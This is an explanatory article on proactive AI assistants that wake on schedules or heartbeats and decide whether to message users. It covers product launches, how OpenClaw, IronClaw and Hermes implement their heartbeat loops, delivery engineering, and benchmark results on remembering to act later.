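# AI assistants that wake on a schedule and decide whether to message the user

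## Chat assistants, scheduled tasks and heartbeats

A proactive AI assistant is a program that uses a language model and can start work and write to its user without receiving a message first. Typically, a timer starts the model every half hour or every few hours. The model reads its notes, the user's inbox and a list of unfinished tasks, then either writes to the user or stays silent until the timer next starts it. In September 2026, Meta and OpenAI released assistants that contact people unasked, and Anthropic began testing one in October.

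A language model runs only when a program calls it by sending it text (the prompt). The model generates an output, and the computation stops. Between calls, it does not track time or process earlier conversations. An ordinary chat assistant is a *reactive assistant*, meaning that its program calls the model only when the user sends a message.

An *agent* is a model connected to a program that gives it tools, which are functions such as "search the inbox" or "send this email". The model outputs a request to use a tool, the program carries out the request and returns the result, and this repeats until the model produces a final output. An agent also has a *session*, the stored transcript of messages and tool calls that the model reads while it works. Usually it also has memory that outlasts any one session, stored in files or a database. A *run* is all the work from the prompt to the final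 output.

Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, says that "always-on" describes only the user's experience. *Long-running agents*, the documentation from Cloudflare, which hosts such programs, describes an agent as something that "exists continuously but runs intermittently". The agent uses no computing power between jobs. When something happens, Cloudflare's platform loads the agent's saved state and hands it the event. Cloudflare calculates that 10,000 agents that are each busy 1% of the time need capacity for about 100 at any moment.

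The agent's continuity therefore comes entirely from stored data. Suppose an agent starts a software test that takes twenty minutes, and its program shuts down while the test runs. When the result arrives, the model has no record of what it was doing unless the program supplies one. Cloudflare lists a few ways to supply it. The program can replay the full conversation, which is simple but makes the model process everything again. It can save a short summary before it stops, with a note on what to do if the test passes or fails. Or it can keep a written plan with the current step marked, which Cloudflare considers the most robust choice for long jobs.

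### Four ways to start a run

None of this requires a user to be present. Something has to make the program call the model, but it doesn't have to be a user's message.

A *scheduled task* is a fixed instruction that the program executes at a set time, such as "every Friday at five, list this weekend's concerts". Engineers call it a cron job, after the scheduler in Unix systems. An *outside event* is a change somewhere else, such as a new email or an edit to shared code, that other software reports to the agent. A *heartbeat* is a recurring timer that wakes the model to check whether anything needs attention, and the model may stay silent. (Cloudflare, like many engineers, uses "heartbeat" for something else, a signal that stops the platform from shutting down a busy program.) A *wake-up* occurs whenever a timer or an event starts the model without a user message.

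| Trigger | Who or what starts the run | Is the content fixed beforehand? | May the run end in silence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User message | The user, at that moment | Yes, by the message | No, the user is waiting |
| Scheduled task | A timer with a stored instruction | Yes, by the instruction | Normally not |
| Outside event | Another person or program | Partly: the event supplies the subject | Depends on the instruction |
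| Heartbeat | A recurring timer | No: anything may turn out to need attention | Yes |

The last column matters most. A reactive assistant never has to decide whether a message is worth sending, and a person who sets up a scheduled task has already decided that it is. With a heartbeat, the model has to decide at every wake-up, usually without knowing what the person is doing at the time.

### Cases that strain the definitions

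A reminder is a scheduled task, though it can look proactive when it arrives. For example, a user might tell her assistant on Monday to remind her at four on Thursday to call the dentist. On Thursday the assistant messages her without a new prompt, but she had already decided that it would send a message, when it would send it, and what it would say. A program could deliver the reminder without any model, as a phone's alarm clock does.

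A daily digest is a less obvious case, because the model may choose everything in it. ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI launched in September 2025, worked this way. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), ChatGPT reviewed the user's saved memory, past chats and feedback each night, along with Gmail and Google Calendar if connected, and researched what seemed relevant. In the morning it delivered a set of illustrated cards. Users could request topics but did not have to. OpenAI warned that some cards would be unhelpful, such as tips for a project the user had already finished.

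The model chose what to put in Pulse, but a set of cards came every morning. A digest that always goes out is a scheduled task, even if the model is free to choose its contents. When OpenAI withdrew Pulse, a thread on the company's forum, *What has ChatGPT Pulse done to help you?*, passed on a prompt from Justin Bleuel of the ChatGPT team that recreates the feature as an ordinary scheduled task. With this prompt, ChatGPT reviews recent chats and interests at eight every morning and chooses four to six items, even on a dull day.

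Monitoring tasks are harder to classify because they share features with both scheduled tasks and heartbeats. Since June 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to set up a recurring check that sends a notification only when there is something to report (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands ChatGPT scheduled tasks with new hub*). The check has the timer and instruction of a scheduled task, but it can stay silent as a heartbeat can. It still differs from a heartbeat in how open the question is. "Has this fare dropped below £200?" has one condition, which the user wrote. A heartbeat gives the model a broader question, such as "is there anything she should know?", and the model has to work out what would count.

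Scheduled tasks and heartbeats differ in degree. An hourly task with the instruction "look through my inbox for anything urgent" is effectively a heartbeat, and both can run on the same machinery. Anthropic sells developers a feature called scheduled deployments. *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes it as a way to run jobs such as a nightly data sync or a weekly compliance scan. One customer, Ando, uses it for agents that watch hiring and sales channels for proposed next steps and follow up when those fall due. What the instruction asks for and whether the run may end without a message are therefore better guides to the difference than a product's name for its timer.

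Some agents are woken by an event, such as an incoming email, rather than by the timer that defines a heartbeat. ChatGPT gained this ability in August 2026, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) list new Gmail messages, Slack channel messages and changes to a proposed code edit on GitHub as events that can start a task. The user decides in advance what the model should do, but the timing depends on the sender. Some things a user may want to know about produce no event. One use that OpenAI advertises for its newest assistant is flagging sales deals that have gone quiet, but a customer who does not write generates no email. Something else has to start the run, and a timer is the natural choice.

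An agent can also choose its own next wake-up time. For example, the model might output "look again at three o'clock", which the program would store as a timer. If the model also writes down what to do at three, it has written a scheduled task, as a user would. If it only changes the gap before the next open-ended check, the result is a heartbeat with a variable period. In both cases, "who starts the run" has two answers, because software fires the timer and the model picked the time. In Cloudflare's sample code, by contrast, a formula sets the wait. The agent repeatedly checks on a video being generated elsewhere, at intervals that lengthen from one minute to a maximum of ten, and the checks don't involve a model.

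### Whether the model prompts itself

The term "self-prompting", sometimes used for these systems, is only partly accurate. On an ordinary heartbeat, the program sends a prompt written by a developer or the user. Cloudflare's sample project runs a progress check every thirty minutes because a programmer, not the model, scheduled it with one line of code. The model cannot tell how much time has passed between checks unless the program includes the time in the prompt.

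The strict sense applies when a model writes the checklist that its later runs will read as instructions, or when it sets a timer for itself. Even then, the later run receives the text only because software stored and supplied it.

Many notes fall in a grey area between these. OpenAI's assistant can look through connected apps before the user asks for anything and save private notes, according to a help page quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. A note like "the landlord has not replied" is a fact, while "Ask about the landlord on Monday" is closer to a prompt. When an assistant sends something odd, it helps to know who wrote the text behind it: the developer, the user, an outsider whose email the model read, or the model itself on an earlier run.

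### How the products arrived

ChatGPT first went beyond replying to messages in January 2025 with Tasks, a feature that let subscribers tell it what to do and when. Pulse followed on 25 September, initially on phones for subscribers to the expensive Pro plan. *ChatGPT Pulse delivers morning updates based on your chat history*, an article from the time of the launch, explains that ChatGPT chooses the subject in Pulse, whereas the user chose it in Tasks. OpenAI argued for the change on the grounds that a chat assistant is limited by what its user knows to ask for.

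Pulse lasted about nine months. In June 2026 OpenAI rebuilt scheduled tasks, added monitoring tasks, and said it would remove Pulse within fourteen days. The new tasks could run at most once an hour, and 9to5Mac quotes OpenAI's warning that unattended tasks "may automatically pause after a period of inactivity". Free users got the new tasks in August, with a limit of three active tasks that run at most once a day.

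Meanwhile, the heartbeat itself spread through OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. It has a heartbeat built in and became popular from the turn of 2026. In *Profoundly Proactive* (2026), M. G. Siegler, an investor who writes about consumer technology, gives OpenClaw some of the credit for the current wave of assistants. He gives more to a startup called Instinct, because its assistant messaged users from the start to tell them what it could do. He argues that people who can ask for anything often ask for nothing, or try one idea that a friend suggested and then stop. This is one enthusiast's account, and he adds that people will get annoyed and switch off an assistant that messages them too often.

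The large companies then launched their assistants within weeks of each other. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. It runs on its own virtual computer in Meta's data centres, so it keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises that Muse returns "when something changes or when it needs approval", and that it makes unprompted suggestions based on details a person mentioned only once. Muse therefore contacts people unasked, but Meta does not say in the announcement whether a timer or an event triggers this.

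On 29 September, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents inside ChatGPT that take on continuing work. At the launch, OpenAI said that dots can message users "with progress, questions, or decisions that need you", as quoted in Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. A dot can work unprompted in two ways. It can run scheduled checks, such as looking at the calendar every morning. It can also do what OpenAI calls proactive research, reading connected apps on its own initiative with tools that cannot send messages to other people or change anything in those apps. The research is the part that resembles a heartbeat, though OpenAI defines it by what the model may access or change rather than by how often it runs.

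Contact became more direct on 28 October, when dots became able to text Pro users in the United States. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) state that a dot "will also text you proactively". In December the company extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide, and to Europe. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes them as finding "ways to help before you ask". Its examples include an unexpected rise in an internet bill.

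Of the three, Anthropic's Claude Duet most plainly matches the definition of a heartbeat. Anthropic announced it on 21 October as a trial for American subscribers, with a waiting list. Duet sends a briefing every morning, which is a scheduled task. It also checks the user's connected accounts every few hours and, Anthropic promises, writes only when something requires attention. The checks are spaced out to limit usage. Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* quotes a statement in which Anthropic told users that nonstop checking would use up their plans' limits much faster and that it was still testing Duet's judgment about when to message. Rooprai's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* reports that the company admitted Duet can misjudge urgency.

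Most published usage figures are for Muse. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October that more than 10 million people had started using it, in the United States and Canada only, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reported from the same call that about a quarter of users engaged with it daily. Sensor Tower, an outside analytics firm, made a similar estimate of 10.9 million downloads, with 2.5 million daily users on 16 October, or about 23% of downloads, according to Exame's *Muse, IA da Meta, supera 10 milhões de downloads nos EUA* (2026). There are no comparable figures for dots. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users, but that figure covers all of ChatGPT on the day dots first became available.

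Even the Muse figures are only loosely related to unasked contact. Zuckerberg named shopping as the most common use, and people may well have asked for most of that shopping themselves. Messages also give users a reason to open the app, so a high daily count could come from welcome messages or from a steady stream of mediocre ones. Telling which would require knowing how many unasked messages Muse sent and how many of those the recipients acted on, but neither Meta nor Sensor Tower gave either number.

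## What happens in one heartbeat

OpenClaw's heartbeat is a good one to study because the developers publish the code and document the settings in detail. A user talks to the program through a messaging app such as Telegram or WhatsApp. A background process called the gateway runs the timers, calls the model and passes messages in both directions.

OpenClaw's heartbeat design changed during 2026. The October version of its documentation, *Heartbeat*, describes the same basic loop as the July version, but several of the parts are different. Version 2.0 came out between the two, on 30 August. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, calls it by far the project's largest update, with changes to "automations", OpenClaw's name for scheduled tasks. The machinery that runs these tasks now also runs the heartbeat.

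| Part of the loop | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | A text file, HEARTBEAT.md | A private note in OpenClaw's database |
| Reply that means "send nothing" | HEARTBEAT_OK | NO_REPLY (the program still accepts the old one) |
| Default recipient of alerts | Nobody | The owner, by direct message |
| Different intervals for different checks | A list inside HEARTBEAT.md | One scheduled task per check |

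The default interval is 30 minutes in both versions, or an hour if the user connects OpenClaw to Claude by logging in to an Anthropic account.

### Checks before the model runs

When the timer fires, ordinary program code runs first, and it calls the model only if several conditions hold.

A heartbeat runs only during the user's active hours, if she has set any. OpenClaw's example is 09:00 to 22:00 in New York. By default, heartbeats run day and night. If the start and end times are the same, such as 08:00 to 08:00, the program skips every heartbeat because it treats the window as zero length rather than a full day.

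OpenClaw skips the heartbeat if the checklist contains only headings, comments or empty checkboxes, to save the cost of a model call. If there is no checklist, the heartbeat still runs and the model works out what to do. IronClaw, a separate assistant with a similar heartbeat and public source code, skips the model call in both cases.

The agent also has to be free. If it is partway through a reply or a scheduled task, or if messages are waiting in the conversation, OpenClaw skips the heartbeat and waits until the next regular time. A check due at 10:00 can slip to 10:30 because the user was chatting. But OpenClaw keeps retrying wake-ups that report an event, such as the end of a long-running command.

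The October version adds a rule that the program skips the heartbeat, without calling the model, if it cannot work out where to send the owner a direct message.

Each of these checks is an *enforced limit*, a restriction that program code applies whatever the model outputs. For example, the timer does not start the model outside the user's active hours, so she does not have to rely on the model to follow them.

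### The prompt and the checklist

Once the checks pass, the program sends the model a heartbeat prompt. A chat model's input consists of labelled messages: instructions from the developer, messages from the user, and the model's own earlier replies. The heartbeat prompt carries the "user" label even though no user has just written anything. OpenClaw sends it word for word as a user message. Sample code in Cloudflare's *Autonomous responses* also adds a "user" message, at nine every morning, that asks the model to summarise what has happened since the last daily digest.

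OpenClaw's default prompt is a few sentences long. It tells the model to follow the checklist if there is one, and to output the silence marker if nothing needs attention. It also contains the line "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats." These are *instructed limits*, which appear only in the prompt and hold only as long as the model follows them. A user can write her own prompt, but it replaces the entire default, so she loses the warning about old tasks unless she copies it.

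The developers seem to have changed their minds about what this prompt is for. In July they called it "intentionally broad" and said it nudged the model to review the inbox and calendar and to check up on "your human" now and then during the day. The prompt printed on the same page contained no such nudges, and it already had the line about old tasks. By October they called the prompt "intentionally narrow" and told users to set up inbox reviews and friendly check-ins as scheduled tasks. A new installation therefore does very little until the user gives it things to check.

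She does that in the checklist. OpenClaw's example has three items:

- scan the inboxes for anything urgent;
- during the day, send a light check-in if nothing else is pending;
- if a task is stuck, write down what is missing and ask Peter next time.

The second item calls for a message when there is no news, so a model that follows this checklist will sometimes write to the user only because the item is on the list.

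In July, the checklist could also contain tasks with their own intervals. In the documentation's example, the model checks for urgent email every 30 minutes and for meetings that need preparation every two hours. The program tracked when each task was due, put only the due tasks into the prompt, and didn't call the model if none was due. On a 30-minute heartbeat, the meeting task would appear in about 12 of the day's 48 prompts. The October version makes each task a separate scheduled task with its own on/off setting and run history, though several due together can still share one run.

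During an October heartbeat, the model can also submit new text that replaces the whole checklist for all later heartbeats, which is self-prompting in the strict sense. In July the checklist was an ordinary file, which the agent could edit if the user asked it to or if she had given it standing permission in her prompt.

The model reads the prompt and the checklist, then calls tools like any other agent. By default, OpenClaw aborts the run after ten minutes, but the model can start a command that continues in the background. When that command finishes, OpenClaw wakes the model again with a much longer time limit (48 hours by default). If the original heartbeat sent no update, OpenClaw records it as "skipped" and gives background work as the reason. The developers warn that this is not an all-clear. A "skipped" heartbeat may be one in which the model did nothing or one in which it started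 a job that is still running.

### What the program does with the reply

A *silence marker* is a fixed string that the model outputs when no message is needed. The program checks the reply for this string, and how it checks can determine whether an alert reaches the user.

When a reply starts or ends with HEARTBEAT_OK, OpenClaw removes the marker and counts the remaining characters. If there are 300 or fewer, it drops the reply. Presumably the allowance exists because models tend to add a remark such as "Inbox checked, all quiet", which the user doesn't need to see.

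But suppose the model outputs "The landlord needs the signed form by noon. HEARTBEAT_OK". The reply contradicts itself, and OpenClaw uses the warning's length to decide whether to deliver it. This warning is well under 300 characters, so the user never sees it. A 400-character version would reach her. Users could change the threshold in July but cannot as of October, and the developers describe it only for the old marker, which some users' custom prompts still request.

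IronClaw drops any reply that contains HEARTBEAT_OK anywhere in it, regardless of the reply's length. If the model writes "I can't answer HEARTBEAT_OK because the boiler alarm is on", IronClaw discards the message, while OpenClaw delivers it because the marker is in the middle.

OpenClaw also lets the model call a tool instead of replying in text. The tool has one field for whether to notify the user and another for the message. If the model calls it, the program ignores any text reply. This keeps the decision from being confused with the message, although the model can still make the wrong decision.

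An alert that passes this step needs a recipient. In July the default was "none": the heartbeat ran and the model could use all its usual tools, but the program sent no messages. A model could have sorted the user's email every half hour without telling her. She could choose a recipient instead, such as "last", the most recent conversation. The October documentation points out that this can be a group chat, where other people could see an alert about a medical appointment. The new default sends alerts to the owner's direct messages, never to a group. The user can still choose "none". The first alert she receives under the new default also explains the periodic checks and how to keep them from sending messages.

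Since October, OpenClaw has stored the result when the model finds something during a heartbeat but chooses not to notify the user. It shows that result to the model the next time the user writes. It does the same with an alert that it failed to deliver. It keeps only the latest result.

Silence can also come from a fault. In IronClaw, an error during a heartbeat counts as a failure, and after three failures in a row the code ends the loop and logs an error without messaging the user. An empty output also counts as a failure, because some models use up their whole output allowance on reasoning and return nothing. If a model responded to a quiet inbox with an empty output, IronClaw would switch off its heartbeat after the third wake-up, and to the user this would look the same as a quiet week. OpenClaw, by contrast, produces a notice when a run fails before the model can reply.

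### The main conversation or a fresh session

By default, an OpenClaw heartbeat runs in the agent's main session, the same one the user chats in. With a different setting, each heartbeat runs in a new session with no earlier messages.

In the main session, the model reads everything the user has recently told it. If she mentioned at lunch that she had cancelled her dentist's appointment, the model can take that into account at the two o'clock heartbeat. In a fresh session, it may see only the appointment in her calendar and remind her to leave on time, unless an earlier run saved the cancellation to memory. But a long conversation also contains many unfinished topics that the model might take up again, which the line about old tasks is meant to prevent.

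IronClaw always uses something like a fresh session. Its code sends the model the general system prompt and the checklist, without chat history. The sample checklist includes checking for unread email, but the request in this part of the code includes no tools, so it seems the model could not open an inbox during the check.

A heartbeat costs much more with the full conversation history than in a fresh session. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers usually charge by the token. OpenClaw's developers estimate that a heartbeat uses about 100,000 tokens with the full history and 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. At 30-minute intervals, the assistant wakes 48 times a day. Setting active hours of 09:00 to 22:00 reduces this to 26, with the first at 09:00 and the last at 21:30, because the window includes its start time but not its end time.

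| Schedule | Wake-ups a day | Tokens a day, main session | Tokens a day, fresh session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 minutes, all day | 48 | 4.8 million | 96,000–240,000 |
| Every 30 minutes, 09:00–22:00 | 26 | 2.6 million | 52,000–130,000 |
| Every hour, all day | 24 | 2.4 million | 48,000–120,000 |

A fresh session thus costs between a twentieth and a fiftieth as much, a far larger saving than active hours give. These figures are rough. Skipped heartbeats cost nothing, but a run with many tool calls can cost more than estimated because the program resends the accumulated text to the model after each result. Many providers also charge less for text the model has processed recently, so the bill may not rise in proportion to the tokens. The user still pays for every check that runs, including those that find nothing.

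Falling prices make this easier to afford. Anthropic cites cheaper models and better judgment about when to check in as reasons for the return of always-on agents. It reports that on one benchmark of long coding tasks, each solved task cost 78% less with Claude Opus 5.5 than with its predecessor, Opus 5, and that the saving on typical work was 40%. These are Anthropic's own figures, and long coding tasks are very different from checking an inbox every half hour.

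A heartbeat in the main session can add its prompt and reply to the stored transcript, even though OpenClaw's web interface hides them from the user when there is nothing to report. Some users assign heartbeats to a small model to save money, and OpenClaw may then keep that model for the next ordinary chat. If the model can read only 32,000 tokens and the chat history has 100,000, the history won't fit and the user will see an error. Running the heartbeat in a fresh session avoids this. IronClaw puts alerts in a separate heartbeat conversation, and a run that produces no alert adds nothing to it.

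### What surrounds the loop

A timer, a prompt and a rule for when to stay silent are enough for a demonstration, but an assistant that runs for months also has to handle crashes and simultaneous events. Anthropic divides the system around such an agent into five parts: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

The event inbox collects everything that might start a run. Without one, each source of events would call the agent directly. If the landlord's email arrived at 10:00, just as the heartbeat fired, two runs would start and both would draft a reply. If the program crashed as the email arrived, no run would ever handle it. Anthropic's solution is a stored list, usually a database table. One piece of code adds events to the list, and a separate worker takes them off and starts the runs. The list also records each event's status, and the program can filter out duplicates.

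Even with an inbox, the developer has to decide what happens when the agent is already busy. Cloudflare tells developers to wait until the conversation is stable, meaning that the model has stopped writing and no request for the user's approval is still open. Its sample code waits up to 30 seconds and then gives up. If the user has left an approval request unanswered when the daily digest is due at nine in the morning, the digest isn't sent, and the only record of this is a warning in the developer's log.

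Timers have to survive a restart, or a reboot on Monday could cancel Thursday's reminder. Cloudflare distinguishes a timer held in memory, which is lost when the program shuts down, from a schedule stored in a database, which can still wake the agent afterwards. OpenClaw also stores its heartbeat schedule.

Memory is what one run passes to the next, such as the checklist and saved notes. Permissions determine what the agent may do without asking. Both matter more when a timer starts the run, because the user may not be there to correct a misunderstanding or answer a question.

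The outbox protects messages from being lost in a crash, as the inbox does for events, by storing each one before the program tries to send it. PraisonAI's *durable delivery*, documentation for a toolkit for building agents, describes how the program checks the outbox at startup and sends any messages still waiting.

Retrying can send the user the same message twice. Photon's *recovery and state* explains that a program can crash after the messaging service accepts a message but before the program records this. On restart, the message appears unsent, so the program sends it again. The solution is to give the message the same identifier on every attempt, so that the messaging service can discard the copy. PraisonAI also uses such identifiers in its own list.

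This works only if the program resends the same text. If it runs the model again, the model may word the alert differently, and no identifier will link the two versions. OpenClaw therefore lets only the delivery queue retry an alert once the alert has entered it. Before that, if a messaging app is not ready, the program waits a minute and repeats the whole heartbeat, and the model may then write something else or nothing.

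### Heartbeats that wait for a pause

Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, allows one heartbeat per conversation. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the user types a command with an interval of at least a minute and an instruction, for example to check a software deployment every ten minutes and report meaningful changes. This is closer to a monitoring task than to OpenClaw's open-ended check, because the user has said what to look at.

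Hermes fires the heartbeat only between turns, so it never interrupts a reply, and a waiting message from the user always goes first. If the agent is busy when an ordinary check is due, OpenClaw skips it and waits for the next scheduled one, whereas Hermes runs the check as soon as the conversation is idle. Missed heartbeats do not accumulate. If a laptop sleeps for three hours with a 15-minute heartbeat, Hermes runs one check when the laptop wakes, not twelve.

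The Hermes prompt tells the model to reply briefly and stop if nothing meaningful has changed. Nous Research calls this the "don't-invent-work guard". In messaging apps, the model can also output a silence marker, and Hermes then sends nothing. Hermes also hides the typing indicator during these runs. OpenClaw shows it by default if the app allows it, so a user may see the assistant typing and then receive no message.

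In the documentation's example, the user asks Hermes to check a set of automated software tests every 15 minutes and summarise the result when they finish. At the first check, only 14 of the 37 tests have finished, but Hermes still reports this and adds "Nothing to report yet". The extra line does little harm in a terminal window that the user already has open, but it would be a nuisance on her phone four times an hour.

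### Variable intervals and revisable messages

A fixed interval of half an hour is too long when a courier is ten minutes away and too short at three in the morning. *Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026) describes ProactiveAgent, an open-source library that sets a new sleep time after each decision. A message from the user ends the sleep early, and the developer can set bounds on the interval between responses. Without those bounds, a model could set a week-long sleep and have no chance to correct it in the meantime.

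Yang's own proposal addresses a different weakness, messages that go out of date before they are sent. A user tells her assistant that she has a job interview tomorrow, and the assistant prepares a good-luck message for the morning. That evening she writes that the employer has cancelled. A simple timer would still send the message. A heartbeat would do better because the model would read about the cancellation when it wakes, but Yang objects that a heartbeat typically schedules only the next decision and has no place to keep several plans that the model can change one at a time.

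Yang's system keeps these plans in a queue with two kinds of entry. A "Send" entry contains a draft message and suits short delays, when the wording will probably still be right. A "Reconsider" entry contains only a time for the model to look at the situation again. Yang recommends a "Reconsider" entry for a follow-up two days later. When either kind of entry comes due, the model has to look at the latest conversation and approve the entry before the system can send a message.

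Code enforces this with three conditions. Let D be the set of entries now due, A the set the model accepts, and R the set it cancels, rewrites or postpones.

- A ⊆ D: the model may accept only entries that are due.
- A ∩ R = ∅: it may not both accept and change the same entry.
- D ⊆ A ∪ R: it must accept or change every entry that is due.

If the model's plan breaks any of these conditions, the program rejects the whole plan, sends nothing and tries again later. It also rejects a plan if the user writes while the model is working. In the interview case, the user might report the cancellation a second before the model finishes a message full of preparation tips. The program then discards the tips and asks for a new plan that takes the news into account.

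Yang keeps the heartbeat alongside the queue, as a recurring timer he calls a dialogue pacemaker, for times when nothing is due and the user has not written. He worries that the model could choose silence at every wake-up forever, so he adds an optional deadline. If the user switches it on, the deadline has passed, and rules such as quiet hours allow contact, the program accepts only a plan that contains at least one message, though the model still chooses the words. This makes some sense for a companion that a lonely user has asked to keep in touch. But for an assistant that watches an inbox, a month without alerts may mean that nothing urgent arrived, and a forced message would interrupt the user for no reason.

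Yang has built a working prototype and illustrates it with a sample dialogue about the interview. This shows that the design can run, but a trial with users would be needed to find out whether it spares them stale messages. The extra check also adds at least one more model call before a waiting draft can be sent.

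## Remembering to act later

*Prospective memory* means carrying out an intention at the right later moment, as opposed to recalling a fact when asked. A woman who walks past a postbox with an unposted letter in her bag has had a lapse of prospective memory, even though she could probably say, if asked, what she meant to do with the letter. Psychologists distinguish a time-based form, such as taking a tablet at nine in the evening, from an event-based form, such as posting a letter when passing a postbox. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) cites a 1984 estimate that lapses of prospective memory make up about half of everyday forgetting.

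An assistant has to remember to act later whenever a user asks for something it cannot do yet. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants her slides shared once they are approved. The paper borrows four stages from psychology: forming the intention, retaining it, initiating it and executing it. The assistant has to store the request and keep it through days of unrelated work. It has to recognise the approval when it comes, and not mistake a discussion about revisions for approval. Then it has to share the slides and drop the intention, or it may share them again.

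A reactive assistant fails at the third stage if the cue arrives while nobody is writing to it. Suppose the approval comes by email at 14:10, but the user is on a train and doesn't open the assistant until the next morning. In between, the program never calls the model, so a better model or a larger memory would make no difference. *Proactive Agent* (2024) describes most agents of its time as dormant until a user instructs them. With a heartbeat, the timer starts the model at 14:30, the model reads the inbox, and the slides can go out that afternoon. This ability to act without a user message is the main thing a heartbeat adds to a chat assistant. A heartbeat is most useful for cues that neither a scheduled task nor an outside event would catch.

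How well an assistant remembers to act later depends partly on how often it wakes. If the timer fires every P minutes, a cue that arrives at a random moment waits P/2 minutes on average before the model can see it. If the cue lasts only L minutes, and L is less than P, the chance that a check catches it is L/P. For example, if a dentist's cancelled slot stays on the booking page for ten minutes, an assistant that checks every 30 minutes would miss it two times out of three. Checking every 15 minutes would double the chance of catching it, but also double the number of model calls.

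### Knowing a fact and acting on it

Once the model is running, it still has to connect what it sees with what it was supposed to do. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this step in ordinary chats. In its dialogues, the user mentions something, such as a cello in the boot of a taxi, and then talks about other things. Later she sends a message that makes the earlier fact matter, such as "I've arrived". The researchers checked whether the model brought up the cello unasked. In a separate test with the same dialogues, they asked the model where the cello was.

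Leading models answered about 98% of the direct questions correctly, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. They were much less reliable at raising the matter without being asked, especially in long conversations. GPT-4.1 acted on 73% of plain cues when the dialogues averaged 2,500 tokens but on only 51% at 40,000 tokens. A heartbeat that runs in a long main session puts the model in a similar position, because the relevant fact is somewhere in the transcript and nobody asks about it.

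GPT-5.2, a newer model set to reason at length, acted on more cues than GPT-4o but was worse at recognizing when no action was needed. It acted on 98% of plain cues, against 63% for GPT-4o. When the user's message also contained an unrelated request, GPT-5.2 acted on 92% and GPT-4o on 22%. Zhang and colleagues also wrote dialogues in which the problem had already gone away, for example because the user had fetched the item. GPT-5.2 correctly left the matter alone in 44% of these and GPT-4o in 83%, partly because GPT-4o missed so many cues in general.

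### PM-Bench's simulated week

Liu and Gabriel published PM-Bench in July 2026. They adapted it from Virtual Week, a board game that psychologists use to study how ageing affects prospective memory. The player moves through ordinary days and has to remember errands.

In PM-Bench, a language model goes through seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step, the model reads a short scene and has to choose one of three everyday activities, such as pouring coffee, to move on. It also sees a menu of other actions, which mixes errands from the user's week with lures that nobody asked for. It can choose several of these or none. In one breakfast scene, the menu includes taking an antibiotic at breakfast, finishing an intake form and cleaning a mug. Only the antibiotic is due. The form is a real task, but the model should wait until the appointment portal posts it.

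Besides the scene, the week has 11 hidden information channels, including email, a bank balance, the appointment portal and the clock. The model sees a channel only if it asks for it. Of the 81 scored tasks, 15 depend on a channel other than the clock. Seven tasks come up on one day and fall due on a later one, and 11 updates cancel, reschedule or change earlier instructions. Before using the week, Liu and Gabriel ran a perfect player through it to confirm that every task still in force was possible.

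Their main score, Set-F1, penalises both missed tasks and false alarms. Let TP be the number of due actions the model chose, FP the number it chose that were not due, and FN the number of due actions it failed to choose, all added up over the whole week. Then

Set-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Suppose three tasks are due at one step: sending a budget note, responding to a rescheduled call and checking in with a manager. The model does the first two, so TP = 2, FP = 0 and FN = 1, and this step alone would score 4/5, or 80%. At another step with three tasks due, the model does one of them and one irrelevant task, so TP = 1, FP = 1 and FN = 2, which gives 2/5, or 40%. Together, the two steps have TP = 3, FP = 1 and FN = 3, which gives 6/10, or 60%.

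If nothing is due and the model chooses nothing, the step doesn't change any of the three counts. That is reasonable for a week full of errands, but a real heartbeat assistant should stay silent at most wake-ups, and correct silence improves Set-F1 only indirectly, by avoiding false alarms.

### Eight models in eight setups

Liu and Gabriel tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex, Llama 3.3 70B, two Mistral models and three sizes of Qwen3. Each model went through the week with no aid, and then with several kinds of help. In one setup, it kept a written to-do list of at most five items and updated it at every step. In another, it could switch on a heartbeat and choose an interval of 30 or 60 simulated minutes. The heartbeat is a reminder that lists channels worth checking but doesn't reveal what is in them. In two more setups, the program switched the heartbeat on automatically at the start of each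 day.

The other three setups used several copies of the model. Three helpers, each with its own role, suggested channels to check and tasks to do, and a coordinator made the final choice. The researchers then replayed the same evidence twice, once deciding by majority vote and once requiring all three helpers to agree.

| Setup | Average Set-F1 | False alarms, eight models together | Channel queries, eight models together | Tasks caught that needed a hidden channel other than the clock |
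|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heartbeat | 60.0% | 199 | 106 | 3.3% |
| To-do ledger | 62.8% | 134 | 118 | 1.7% |
| Heartbeat the model may switch on | 65.1% | 178 | 130 | 10.0% |
| Automatic, every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 | 172 | 10.8% |
| Automatic, every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 203 | 15.8% |
| Three helpers and a coordinator | 45.2% | 273 | 1,661 | 5.0% |
| Majority vote | 37.2% | 655 | 1,661 | 16.7% |
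| Unanimous vote | 35.3% | 279 | 1,661 | 3.3% |

(Some figures in the last column come from adding up the results that Liu and Gabriel give for each channel.)

The PM-Bench tasks in the last column are the most like a heartbeat's job, because nothing in the scene gives the model a reason to act. Eight models had a total of 120 chances to catch such a task. They caught 4 with no heartbeat and 19 with an automatic one every half hour. The heartbeat helped, but even the best single-agent setup missed more than four in five. In one run, GPT-5.4 had a task that depended on news about a library hold, but it never requested the channel with that news and did nothing.

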